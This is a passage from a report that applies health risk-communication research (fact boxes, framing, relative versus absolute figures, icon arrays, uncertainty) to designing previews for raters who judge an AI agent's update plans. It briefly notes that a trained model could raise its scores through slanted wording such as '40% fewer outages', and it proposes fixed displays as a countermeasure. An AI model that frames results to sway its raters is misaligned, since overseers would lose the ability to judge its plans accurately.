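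The choice of group can favour one option even if the label is clear. If the figure for Plan A comes from small firms with simple software and the figure for Plan B comes from large firms, the table compares the firms as much as the plans. WHO's *Harding Center for Risk Literacy* describes COVID-19 tables that avoid this by comparing, for instance, 1,000 vaccinated adults under 60 with 1,000 unvaccinated adults of the same age.

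### Trials of fact boxes

Researchers have tested such tables, which they call fact boxes. A fact box fits on one page and shows how often the main benefits and harms occur with and without a treatment. Schwartz and Woloshin developed the drug facts box for prescription drugs, using data from the reviews that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out before approving a drug. Their box for Abilify shows that, out of every 100 patients, 11 more had an important improvement in their depression with the drug than without it, and 21 more had akathisia.

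Most people could read drug facts boxes. In a study with 274 participants, the box for the drug tamoxifen had nine rows and two columns of data, and people answered four out of five questions about it correctly on average. The boxes also affected choices in a randomised trial in which 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* explains that some of the advertisements had a drug facts box in place of the usual small print. With the box, 68% chose the objectively better drug, compared with 31% without it.

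A later trial with 2,944 people tested a short explanation of surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. Of the people given the explanation, 71% chose a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those not given it. "The installer finished without errors" is a surrogate outcome for an update, since the company cares whether its staff can take orders. If a preview has to use a surrogate, it should include a note on what the surrogate fails to measure.

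The heartburn trial doesn't show that tables are better than text, because the usual advertisements rarely contain figures on benefits. Schwartz and Woloshin also invented the box and co-founded a company that distributes it. Brick and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which 2,305 people in the UK read about either flu vaccines or antibiotics for ear infections. Half read a fact box and half read the same information as text.

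| Measure | Fact box | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Would recommend the treatment to a relative | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Feeling informed (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 5.43 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| Questions answered from memory after six weeks | 29.8% | 27.7% |

The table improved understanding at every level of education but had no clear effect on what people would recommend. This may be because neither treatment was clearly right or wrong, whereas one of the heartburn drugs was better, or because both groups had the same facts. The two trials suggest that a table helps people find a figure, but changes their choices mainly when it contains a fact they would otherwise have missed. So choosing the right rows for a preview is probably more important than laying them out well.

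Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), which Woloshin co-wrote, concludes that most consumers can understand such data and that the format improves decisions. A German guideline for health information was more cautious. Its developers found only two small trials they could include and made no clear recommendation, according to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (2023). Brick and colleagues noted that every earlier experiment favoured the fact box, and warned that studies without an effect may have gone unpublished. The gain in comprehension is the best supported of these results, because their own trial was large and they registered its analysis in advance.

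### How far, how many and how much detail

Fact boxes deal with one decision whose options are already known. An AI agent's action leads to further actions, so a preview could continue for many steps and branch at each one. He and Lim say a designer has to choose how far ahead to look, how many alternative futures to show and how much detail to give. They describe the trade-offs in each choice but ran no experiment, so they can't say where the best balance lies.

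Their travel example, in which avoiding a 30% risk of delay costs $50, shows why it matters how far ahead a preview looks. The safer flight is worth the money if a delay would cost the traveller more than about $167, since 0.3 × 167 is 50. To judge that, the traveller needs to know what would happen after a delay. If another flight leaves an hour later, the delay matters little, but if the next one leaves in the morning, the traveller has to pay for a hotel room and loses half a day.

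He and Lim warn that uncertainty builds up as a simulation goes deeper. If each simulated step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven steps in a chain are right only 48% of the time. For the update plans, the developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by basing a month-ahead forecast on records of past updates and counting the break-ins after 30 days, rather than simulating each day.

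On breadth, a single future is easy to read but can give the rater tunnel vision, while several may overwhelm them. He and Lim add that the futures should differ in ways that matter. In their example, one alternative is a flight to a different airport, which the traveller hadn't considered. Three versions of the same route at slightly different times would take up as much of the screen and add little. (How many possible futures to show for each option is a separate question, which belongs with uncertainty.)

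A dry run gives a detailed preview but takes time, while a language model's quick sketch may leave out something important or make something up. Detail also gives the rater more to read. In *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022) gave 1,119 American adults with rheumatoid arthritis or related conditions a leaflet about an invented drug. People whose leaflet had extra explanations of the warnings and side effects understood the side effects less well.

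Limiting a text to what readers need for the decision seems to improve comprehension. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, a trial with 311 participants, compared three texts about an abortion drug. People who read a text limited to "decision critical" information scored 6.34 on comprehension, against 5.40 with the FDA's text and 5.50 with a seller's, although participants found the FDA's text just as readable. For an update, a preview could show only the table and put definitions and sources behind a link.

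### Choosing the outcomes before seeing any plan

Someone who chooses the outcomes after reading the plans can pick ones that favour a particular plan, perhaps without meaning to. Medical research has the same problem, and Schwartz and Woloshin list the selective reporting of favourable outcomes among the faults of published drug trials. The remedy is to choose the outcomes before reading the plans. *How to present an informative summary of findings table for systematic reviews* (Hilgart, Miles and Chase, 2024) tells Cochrane reviewers to pick up to seven outcomes when they write the review's protocol. These must include both desirable and undesirable outcomes, with the times at which researchers measured them.

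A similar rule for previews would have five steps, all of which the developer completes before the trained model writes anything:

1. Write down the decision, the kinds of option (including no action), the reference class and the time span.
2. Collect possible outcomes from records of past incidents and from people who would have to live with the result.
3. Keep up to seven that are serious or common and that could differ between the options. At least one should be able to count against each option.
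4. Define each outcome so that two people checking the records later would agree on whether it happened.
5. Date the list and use it for every plan, with a figure or "not known" in every cell.

In the third step, severity and frequency can conflict. McDowell and colleagues prefer severe outcomes to mild ones and common outcomes to rare ones, but note that common side effects are often mild. The formula for omissions helps because it multiplies importance by the likely difference in frequency. If a break-in is 20 times as bad as an hour of overtime, and the plans differ by 2 in 100 for break-ins and 10 in 100 for overtime, the break-in scores 40 (20 × 2) and overtime scores 10 (1 × 10). The break-in therefore deserves its row.

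The fourth step is modeled on clinical trial registration. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026) explains that researchers must name the exact measurement and time point, not just a broad label such as "pain". For an update, "disruption" would be too broad, but anyone can check an outcome such as "nobody can take orders for an hour or more".

A fixed list of outcomes can miss a harm that nobody expected, such as an agent's script switching off the alerts that reveal a break-in. Raters, or a checker independent of the trained model, should be able to propose a new row. The forecaster should then fill in that row for every option, so that it can't count against one plan alone.

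For the update, the steps could produce the table below. The company fills in the importance column first, and the figures stay blank until the forecaster has assessed the plans. Each figure is a number out of 100 companies that use the same order software and have between 100 and 500 computers.

| Outcome within 30 days | No update | Plan A | Plan B | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take orders for an hour or more | __ | __ | __ | __ |
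| Some staff, but not all, can't take orders for an hour or more | __ | __ | __ | __ |
| An attacker gets in through the known security hole | __ | __ | __ | __ |
| The company permanently loses order records, without a break-in | __ | __ | __ | __ |
| Administrators have to work overnight to fix a problem | __ | __ | __ | __ |
| All staff can use the new version's faster order search | __ | __ | __ | __ |

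The main benefit of updating is shown as fewer break-ins than in the "no update" column. The table needs 18 figures, as many as the tamoxifen box, although the people in that study read one box and a rater may read hundreds. Some rows overlap, since a stoppage can lead to a night of repairs. The importance assigned to overnight work should therefore cover only the overtime, or the total will count the lost orders twice.

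### How much each outcome matters

In medicine, patients fill in something like the importance column through values clarification. One approach is to describe what an outcome is like. The IPDAS criteria listed in *Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making* include describing the physical, psychological and social experience of each option's consequences. The other is to ask patients directly what matters most to them, commonly by having them rank the outcomes, rate each one on a scale, or say how much of one they would accept to avoid another.

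The choice between the two plans depends on whether a break-in is more than two and a half times as bad as a stoppage, and some of these exercises are better than others for finding that out. A ranking that puts break-ins first can't settle it, because the ranking would be the same whether the ratio was 2 or 4. Many people who rate a stoppage 5 and a break-in 10 on a ten-point scale don't mean that a break-in is exactly twice as bad, so their ratings can't be read as a ratio of 2. The most direct question is "How many company-wide stoppages would be as bad as one break-in?"

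According to *Availability and effectiveness of decision aids for supporting shared decision making*, IPDAS treats a match between informed patients' choices and the features that matter most to them as a sign that a decision aid is effective. The evidence that aids achieve this match is weak when the measure excludes knowledge. A developer therefore has little reason to expect that asking raters to reflect on their values will make their ratings more accurate. The stronger reason to record how much each feature matters to raters is that the developer can then see, and if necessary replace, the values behind a rating.

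Replacement matters because raters usually have to apply somebody else's values. Suppose a rater thinks a break-in is twice as bad as a stoppage. Plan A then has a total harm of 8 and Plan B has 7, so the rater picks Plan B. The company, which uses a ratio of 4, would want Plan A. If the developer records only the choice, it can't tell that the rater and the company disagree about values. A guideline such as "take security seriously" doesn't prevent this, because both ratios fit it. A guideline for raters should include the ratio, or at least worked examples on either side of the ratio at which the better plan changes.

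The Harding Center for Risk Literacy's *Fact Boxes* lists a randomised trial by Loizeau and colleagues (2019) on decisions about antibiotics and artificial hydration in advanced dementia, when patients can rarely decide for themselves. Fact boxes reduced decisional conflict in that trial. This suggests that a table makes it easier to choose for someone else, but not that people choose what the patient would have wanted.

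If the forecaster supplies the frequencies and the company supplies the importance of each outcome, a program can add up the totals without a rater. The rater's job is then to find errors in the table. A rater who spots the incompatible add-on might raise the figure for stoppages under Plan A from 6 to 20. Plan A's total then becomes 20 + 4 = 24, compared with 13 for Plan B, so Plan B is now the better plan.

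The developer should therefore ask each rater for their own estimate of each frequency and for an overall choice, and keep both separate from the importance. If the choice disagrees with the totals, the rater should explain why. They may have made a mistake, or they may care about something missing from the list, which the developer could not have learned from the choice between Plan A and Plan B alone.

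When a user approves an action by their own agent, the values that matter are the user's, but the user may not know them in advance. He and Lim expect people to discover preferences while exploring simulated futures, as a traveller might realise only on seeing the options that arriving rested matters more than saving $50. The user should therefore be able to change the importance of an outcome after seeing the figures. In training, the company's importance values should stay fixed across a batch of comparisons, because otherwise the plans could influence the standard raters use to judge them.

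## Putting the probabilities into words, numbers and pictures

After the developer has fixed the list of outcomes and the forecaster has supplied the figures, someone has to decide how the screen will express them. Suppose a new forecast predicts outages in 5 of 100 updates under Plan A and 3 of 100 under Plan B, where an outage means that nobody can take orders for an hour or more. A preview could truthfully describe Plan B as having "40% fewer outages" or "2 fewer outages per 100 updates". In medical experiments, switching between such wordings changed many people's decisions, although the facts stayed the same.

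### Why no format is best for everything

The largest collection of evidence is Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments that gave people the same health-related numbers in different formats. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) checks 35 recommendations that IPDAS experts published in 2021 against the review's 1,119 findings on probabilities, drawn from 316 papers.

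A finding is one combination of a reader's task, a pair of formats and a measured result. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, give the example of a study that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of symbols, often 100, in which the coloured ones show how many people have the outcome). If the study measures what people remember, whether they can pick out the best treatment and which treatment they choose, it produces nine findings, three for each of the three pairs of formats.

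The reviewers sorted the evidence this way because a format that serves one purpose can work against another. People are more likely to choose a treatment when they read its effect as a relative difference, but they calculate more accurately from absolute probabilities. A campaign against smoking might reasonably use relative differences to persuade, but a developer who wants raters to judge a plan by its consequences should use absolute probabilities.

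The reader's task also matters when choosing a format. A user who approves one action judges a single probability, while a rater choosing between two plans must compare probabilities and then weigh several outcomes together. For example, people tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays for comparing two probabilities, but Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker found no consistent preference when only one probability is shown.

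Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong support for icon arrays that show the whole group and for giving every probability the same denominator. They found equally strong reasons to avoid verbal terms such as "rare", the "1 in X" format and relative risks. Support was weaker for placing a number in context and for labels such as "high risk". No finding contradicted the IPDAS advice, but many common recommendations still lack good evidence.

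All these experiments involved health, and the reviewers excluded studies of professional audiences. Applying the results to raters is therefore an analogy throughout.

### The two outage figures in eleven formats

Three of the review's articles cover the formats a preview is most likely to use. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers how well people understand a difference between two probabilities. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers how large the difference seems to people and what they decide. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers reactions to single probabilities.

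| Format | What the rater would read | Effect on readers in health studies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates per 100 | 5 in 100 against 3 in 100 | Easier to calculate with than percentages or 1 in X | Strong |
| Percentages | 5% against 3% | Each risk seems about as large as with rates per 100 | Strong |
| Relative difference | 40% fewer outages with Plan B | The benefit seems larger, and more people choose it | Strong |
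| Absolute difference | 2 fewer outages per 100 with Plan B | Fewer people choose the option than with the relative figure | Strong |
| Number needed | 50 updates per outage avoided | Fewer people choose the option than with most other formats | Strong |
| 1 in X | 1 in 20 against 1 in 33 | Each risk seems larger | Strong |
| Chance of avoiding harm | 95% against 97% have no outage | The benefit attracts fewer people | Strong |
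| Words | "Common" for both plans | The risk seems larger than with the matching number | Strong |
| Baseline plus difference | 3 in 100, and 2 more with Plan A | The extra harm causes less concern | Moderate |
| Affected icons only | Five icons against three | The difference seems larger, and more people act on it | Strong |
| Full icon arrays | Two grids of 100, with 5 and 3 coloured | Each risk seems smaller than with numbers alone | Strong |

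The reviewers call evidence strong when at least two reasonably credible findings largely agree. The rating reflects their confidence that an effect exists, so an effect with strong evidence can still be small.

### Relative and absolute differences

The 40% is the difference in risk divided by the risk under Plan A, or (5 − 3)/5, so it doesn't show the baseline. If outages followed 5 in 10,000 updates under Plan A and 3 in 10,000 under Plan B, Plan B would still cause 40% fewer outages, but it would prevent only 2 per 10,000 updates. A rater who sees only the percentage can't tell these situations apart. The percentage also depends on the direction of the comparison, since Plan A causes 67% more outages than Plan B.

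*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect in a trial with 2,978 people, mostly in North America and Norway. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and could take a daily statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for $50 a month. They rated how bad heart disease, the cost and the daily pill would be, and were then shown how well the drug works in one of six formats.

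The drug reduced the ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to 4.2%. Three of the six formats presented this as a relative reduction of 30%, an absolute reduction of 1.8 percentage points, or one case avoided for about every 56 people treated. The other three used the rates with and without the drug, plain counts of people, and the number of tablets patients would have to take to prevent one case (roughly 200,000).

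Of the people who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the statin, compared with 51% to 56% in the other five groups. The gap was about 20 percentage points both among people who thought heart disease was no worse than the cost and the pills together and among those who thought it was much worse. Seeing the relative figure therefore made people more likely to choose the drug whether or not their own values favoured it.

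People in all six groups were about equally confident in their decisions. When they later compared the six formats, 30% preferred the relative figure and 31% preferred plain counts, so a developer can't identify a biased format by asking raters which one they prefer.

The effect was smaller in a Danish trial. In *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) interviewed 1,169 people aged 40 to 59 about a similar drug. Of those shown the relative reduction, 73% agreed to take it, compared with 67% of those shown either the absolute reduction or the number needed to treat. When the first group then saw the same effect in all the formats, with a picture, their agreement fell to 67%. Stovring and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because everyone knew the baseline risk from the start.

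The Danish result suggests that a relative figure does most harm when it stands alone. It also gives a reason to doubt that a good format is enough. Among people with a 15% risk of a fatal heart attack, 72% accepted a drug that reduced the risk by 5 percentage points, and 67% accepted one that reduced it by 10. Doubling the benefit didn't increase acceptance, even though these people had both the absolute figure and the baseline.

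Doctors respond to relative figures as well. Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, asked Swedish general practitioners at lectures to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years. When the lecturer said the drug would halve her risk of cardiovascular death, 68% said they would take it. When he said it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% said they would. In another example, agreement fell from 86% to 16%.

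This contrast is much larger than the one in the statin trial, partly because the question switched both from a relative to an absolute figure and from the risk of dying to the chance of avoiding death. The same audiences also answered both versions in turn, without randomisation. The study shows how far wording can change trained people's answers, but not how much each switch contributed. For the update plans, the equivalent change is from "40% fewer outages" to "the chance of avoiding an outage rises from 95% to 97%".

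A preview can also favour a plan by changing format between rows. The forecast for break-ins is still 1 in 100 updates under Plan A and 3 in 100 under Plan B. "40% fewer outages and 2 more break-ins per 100" makes Plan B sound good, while "2 fewer outages per 100 and three times as many break-ins" makes it sound reckless. As part of the IPDAS advice, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) recommends using one format for every option and outcome wherever possible.

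In the earlier example, gentler wording in the preview raised a plan's score by 0.2 points. Using a relative figure could gain a trained model much more. Carling and colleagues estimate that a relative figure multiplied the odds of choosing the statin by 2.4. If raters reacted as strongly, "40% fewer" would raise a plan's score by about 0.9 points (the natural logarithm of 2.4). The forecaster should therefore output only the numbers, and a fixed program should display them.

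### Two formats that make comparison harder

Under Plan A, 1 update in 20 causes an outage, and under Plan B, about 1 in 33 does. The smaller risk has the larger number, so the rater has to reverse the usual order to see which plan is safer. The rater also has to convert the two figures before subtracting them.

A second fault of "1 in X" is that it can make a risk seem larger or more worrying, even when there is nothing to compare. Ancker and colleagues collected 22 findings on this, and 16 showed the effect. Bonner and colleagues describe it as small but consistent, and no more common among people who are bad with numbers. One possible reason is that the one affected person in "1 in 20" is easier to picture than the other 19. A user may refuse an agent's action when told it has a "1 in 20" chance of causing an outage, but approve the same action when told the chance is "5 in 100".

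The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute difference. For the two plans, that is 1/0.02, or 50 updates per outage avoided. People tend to find such figures unpersuasive, and Stovring and colleagues cite research suggesting this is because most people have no experience of judging whether 50 is good or bad. For a company planning one update, the figure doesn't describe anything that will happen. It would be more useful to the software's maker, whose customers might run 10,000 updates and avoid 200 outages.

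### Counting the outages or the updates that go well

"5 in 100 have an outage" and "95 in 100 have no outage" state the same fact, the first in what psychologists call a loss frame and the second in a gain frame. The frame affects how large a benefit looks. Reducing outages from 5 to 3 in 100 cuts them by two fifths, but it raises the number without an outage by only about 2%, from 95 to 97. In the three findings on treatment benefits that Benda and colleagues combined, people were generally more willing to accept a treatment described as reducing a harm than one described as increasing the chance of avoiding it.

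Framing also changes how likely an event seems. In all 11 findings on good events that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, the event seemed more likely when people read the chance that it would happen ("a 90% chance of success") than when they read the chance that it would not ("a 10% chance of failure"). The same was true of bad events in four of eight findings, and the other four showed no effect.

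The effect of framing can even reverse when one option is certain. Suppose one plan is certain to close the order system for an hour, while another usually causes no closure but occasionally causes a day-long one. By analogy with two medical findings, the second plan would look better if the preview gave the chance of no closure, and worse if it gave the chance of a day-long closure.

The obvious remedy is to give both numbers, but few decision aids do. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, an audit of 198 aids, found only 10 that used both frames for the same information and another 66 that used only the negative frame. Two numbers take more screen space than one, but a full icon array shows both, because the rater sees the 5 coloured icons and the 95 others together.

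### Words and labels

Some people prefer words to numbers because words seem easier, but they understand the risk less accurately from words. Under the European Commission's standard terms, a side effect is "common" if its chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. By that standard, outages are "common" under both Plan A and Plan B, so the word doesn't show the difference between the plans.

The word also makes each risk seem larger. In the 12 findings on the Commission's terms that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people generally thought a side effect was more likely or more worrying when they read the term instead of the matching number. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reached a similar conclusion from ten randomised trials. Other words can make a risk seem either larger or smaller than the number does. Readers react differently to "rare" and "0.1%", for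 example, but nobody can reliably predict which will seem larger.

Adding words to the numbers may also mislead people. Bonner and colleagues cite newer studies in which the combination made people overestimate risks, while Ancker and colleagues found inconsistent results. All 198 aids in the audit nevertheless used verbal terms such as "small chance", and 49 used them without numbers in at least one section.

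Evaluative labels such as "high risk" suggest how to feel about a number, and they can help people use it. In one study that Bonner and colleagues describe, people comparing the quality of medical care used the figures more when they came with labels such as "poor" and "excellent", and those with weak number skills relied less on their mood. But labels can also exaggerate. Calling a test result "abnormal" changed how people saw their risk by more than the number alone did, and in other research labels led people to choose against their own values.

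The last of these problems is serious for a preview, because whether 5 outages in 100 is "high" depends on how bad an outage is, which is for the company to judge, not the forecaster. A label also needs a cut-off. If "high" starts at 4 in 100, Plan A is high-risk and Plan B isn't, though they differ by only 2 in 100. If it starts at 6, both plans get the same label. Whoever sets the cut-off can therefore decide whether the difference looks important. A company that wants labels should set the cut-offs itself, before anyone writes a plan.

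### Pictures

An icon array for Plan A has 100 icons, 5 of them coloured to show outages, and the array for Plan B has 3 coloured. If the designer removes the uncoloured icons, Plan A looks nearly twice as bad, because the rater can compare the outages only with each other and sees a relative difference instead of an absolute one. A bar chart whose scale stops at 6 instead of 100 has the same effect.

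Leaving out the unaffected icons exploits denominator neglect, which also occurs when people read numbers. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining the risk of broken bones, defines it as the tendency to focus on the number of cases and ignore the size of the group. Full arrays counteract it by showing the whole group.

It is less certain how much a full array adds to a preview that already contains "5 in 100" and "3 in 100". According to Ancker and colleagues, adding one doesn't usually change how large a single risk seems. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that graphics make differences easier to calculate. However, *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* cites a study of cancer screening in which people understood fact boxes with icon arrays no better than fact boxes with numbers. There is also moderate evidence that a pair of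 full arrays makes people more willing to act on a difference than numbers alone do.

Animating the picture makes it worse. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 people to choose between two hypothetical treatments for thyroid cancer. The treatments worked equally well and caused fatigue equally often, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% of patients and the other in 14%. The update plans also differ by 2 in 100.

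Participants saw the risks in one of ten kinds of icon array. The plainest kept the coloured icons still and grouped together at the bottom. Other versions scattered the icons across the grid, made them appear one at a time, or shuffled them, sometimes when the user pressed a button. The researchers hoped that movement would convey both the size of a risk and its randomness.

No animation did significantly better than the plain array. Among numerate people, 84.8% chose the better treatment with the plain array, but only 67.6% did when they had to press the button to shuffle scattered icons. Less numerate people chose correctly about three quarters of the time, whichever version they saw. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that numerate people usually count the icons, and that movement stops them. Icons that appeared one by one in a block did no harm, and scattered icons did less harm if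 they settled into a block.

Even with the plain array, only 65% of the more numerate participants and 47% of the others could say which treatment caused more mouth and throat problems. Raters might just as easily miss a gap between 5 and 3 in 100, so a preview should print the difference as well as draw it.

### Natural frequencies for warnings

A preview may also include a warning from an automatic checker that looks for harmful plans. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful, and the checker flags 90% of harmful plans and about 5% of harmless ones. It is tempting to conclude that a flagged plan is 90% likely to be harmful. The correct calculation is

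$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

Natural frequencies give the same information as counts from a single group. Of 1,000 plans, 10 are harmful, and the checker flags 9 of them. It also flags 50 of the 990 harmless plans. There are 59 flags altogether, and 9 of them are right, which is again about 15%. The counts are easier to use because they already reflect how few plans are harmful, so the reader only has to add 9 and 50 and compare the total with 9. (Carling and colleagues use "natural frequencies" more loosely, for plain counts of people with and without a treatment.)

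In the same group of 1,000, the checker leaves 941 plans unflagged, and 1 of those is harmful. A rater who knows the results for both flagged and unflagged plans can see that a flag is a good reason to look closely at a plan, but a poor reason to reject it without looking.

Even with natural frequencies, most people need the answer worked out for them. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The screen should therefore state the result directly: "Of every 59 plans flagged like this one, 9 are harmful."

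That sentence is true only for the group of plans its numbers came from. If 100 of every 1,000 plans were harmful, the same checker would flag 90 of those and about 45 harmless ones, so two thirds of its flags would be correct. A developer who moves the checker from routine updates to riskier work has to recalculate this share.

### Raters with different number skills

Bonner and colleagues note that less numerate people find it harder to locate and compare figures. Their main advice is to do the arithmetic for the reader, for example by calculating differences. A program can easily do this on every screen of a preview.

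They also report some evidence that "5 in 100" seems larger than "5%", especially to less numerate people, but Ancker and colleagues found no reliable difference. Evidence on which format people understand better is also mixed. People calculate more easily with rates per 100, but in one large study they answered questions about differences better when a table gave percentages. Using one format consistently probably matters more than which of the two is used.

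Hiring raters who are good with numbers won't make up for a misleading format. Adjusting for numeracy barely changed the effect of the relative figure in the statin trial, and the shuffled icons mostly harmed the people with better number skills.

### Effects on understanding, feelings and behaviour

Researchers have studied how the format of a probability affects people's perceptions and feelings far more than how it affects their behaviour. For single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues counted 282 findings on how large or worrying a risk seemed, but only 67 on behaviour or intended behaviour. In those 67, only three things had a well-supported effect: the "1 in X" format, framing, and anecdotes about people who had experienced the outcome.

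For differences between probabilities, there were more findings on behaviour and intentions (94), but many of the studies asked only what people would do in an imagined situation. When researchers followed people over time, format seemed to matter less. In one study, the choice of graphic made no difference to whether patients kept to their medication or lifestyle changes after three months. In another, replacing words with numbers didn't change how many people had bowel cancer screening within six months.

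This gap is a bigger problem for doctors than for developers. A patient who decides to take a statin has to keep taking it for years, while a rater just presses a button a minute after reading the preview. The imagined choices in these experiments are therefore fairly similar to ratings.

The gap in evidence about understanding is more worrying. Benda and colleagues had only 53 findings on how well people understand differences, and most of the evidence was weak. Results about perception can't fill this gap, because showing that a format makes an effect seem larger doesn't show whether it makes people's view of the effect more or less accurate. In the statin trial, nobody could say what share of people ought to take the drug, so we can't be certain that 74% was too high, but the same facts should not have produced both 74% and 53%.

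### A default format for rater screens

A reasonable default is a small table of counts, with the same group, period and denominator in every row:

| Out of 100 companies that update this way, within 30 days | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take orders for an hour or more | 5 do, 95 don't | 3 do, 97 don't | 2 fewer with Plan B |
| An attacker gets in through the known security hole | 1 does, 99 don't | 3 do, 97 don't | 2 more with Plan B |

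In row headings like these, "do" means "have this problem". A column for making no update should sit beside the two plans. The screen should leave out relative figures, "1 in X" and "number needed" figures, verbal terms and labels. It should also leave out stories about single companies and messages about what most raters chose, because both sway people's choices. The forecaster's confidence in each number needs separate treatment.

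Some parts of this table have better evidence than others. Health studies strongly support using common denominators and leaving out relative figures. The table gives both frames because there is evidence that either one alone can bias people, but the trials described here didn't test whether giving both removes the bias. The difference column is based on the IPDAS advice to do the arithmetic. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that adding a difference makes the larger risk seem smaller, which is an acceptable drawback if raters would otherwise miss the gap.

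If an outcome is rarer than 1 in 100, every row should switch to a denominator of 1,000, so the outage figures become 50 and 30. If only the rare row changed, raters might compare 5 with, say, 4 and overlook that the 5 is out of 100 and the 4 is out of 1,000.

Icon arrays are optional, but a developer who uses them should include them in every row, because showing them only for outages would draw attention away from the break-ins. The arrays should show all 100 icons, with the coloured ones in a block and no animation. Raters who see hundreds of previews may do better with the numbers alone, and the developer can test previews with and without arrays on past updates.

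When a user approves a single action, the table needs one column for the action and one for not taking it.

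## Showing uncertainty, and one simulated future or many

The default table puts outages at 5 in 100 for Plan A and 3 in 100 for Plan B. Even if both figures are right, nobody can tell whether this company would be one of the 5 under Plan A. The figures may also be wrong, because the forecaster had few records or unsuitable ones. The first problem is chance, the randomness of future events, which Trevena and colleagues call aleatory uncertainty. The second is ignorance, a lack of the knowledge needed to predict those events, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

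### Chance in the world and ignorance in the forecaster

More records make the estimated outage rate more precise, but they don't remove the chance involved in any one update. Suppose the forecaster found 5 outages in 100 past updates like Plan A and 3 in 100 like Plan B. The true rate could be from about 2 to 11 in 100 for Plan A and from 1 to 8 for Plan B (95% intervals), so it is hard to tell from these records which plan is safer. With the same rates in 10,000 updates of each kind, the ranges shrink to 4.6–5.4 and 2.7–3.4, and Plan B is clearly safer. Even then, the next company to use Plan A has a 5% chance of an outage.

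Such ranges reflect only sampling variation, but the forecaster may also lack a relevant fact about the case. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests world models on pairs of situations where the screen and the action are identical but the software's hidden state differs, so the correct predictions differ too. An incompatible add-on is one such hidden fact. If half of all companies have one, and outages follow 8 in 100 of their updates but only 2 in 100 updates at other companies, a forecaster that can't see the add-on will predict 5 in 100 for every company.

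Not knowing whether the add-on is there makes no difference to a rater who has to choose immediately, because 5 in 100 is still the best available estimate. It matters when someone could check first. Five minutes spent looking for the add-on would change the estimate to either 8 or 2 in 100, although checking could not remove the uncertainty due to chance. A preview should therefore name the missing fact as well as give a range.

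A wide range can also count against a plan. Trevena and colleagues cite many studies, mostly of hypothetical choices outside health, in which people avoided options whose probabilities were unclear. Raters who did the same would mark down plans with few precedents, and training would then favour familiar methods. If a company wants that caution, it should say so in its guidelines for raters.

### Ranges, caveats and quality ratings

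The table shows ways of displaying each kind of uncertainty for Plan A.

| Display | Kind of uncertainty | What the rater would see |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Chance | 5 in 100 companies have an outage |
| Scattered icons | Chance | 5 coloured icons at random places in a grid of 100 |
| Range | Ignorance | Between 2 and 11 in 100 |
| Verbal caveat | Ignorance | "This figure could be somewhat higher or lower" |
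| Quality rating | Ignorance | "Evidence: low, because most records come from smaller companies" |
| Sampled outcomes | Chance, and ignorance if the forecaster also varies its assumptions | Twenty simulated months, one of them with an outage |

Stating uncertainty only slightly reduced people's trust in numbers and their source in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020). Participants, including readers of the BBC News website in one experiment, saw figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell mostly when it was stated in words, and a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. These results may reassure developers who worry that raters will trust them less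 if they admit ignorance.

Quality ratings affect readers more when they are low. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic on how well eye protection prevents infection. People who read that the evidence was low quality trusted it less, and thought eye protection less effective, than people who saw no rating. A "high" rating made no clear difference. Readers apparently assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, which is a strong reason to tell raters when a forecast is weak.

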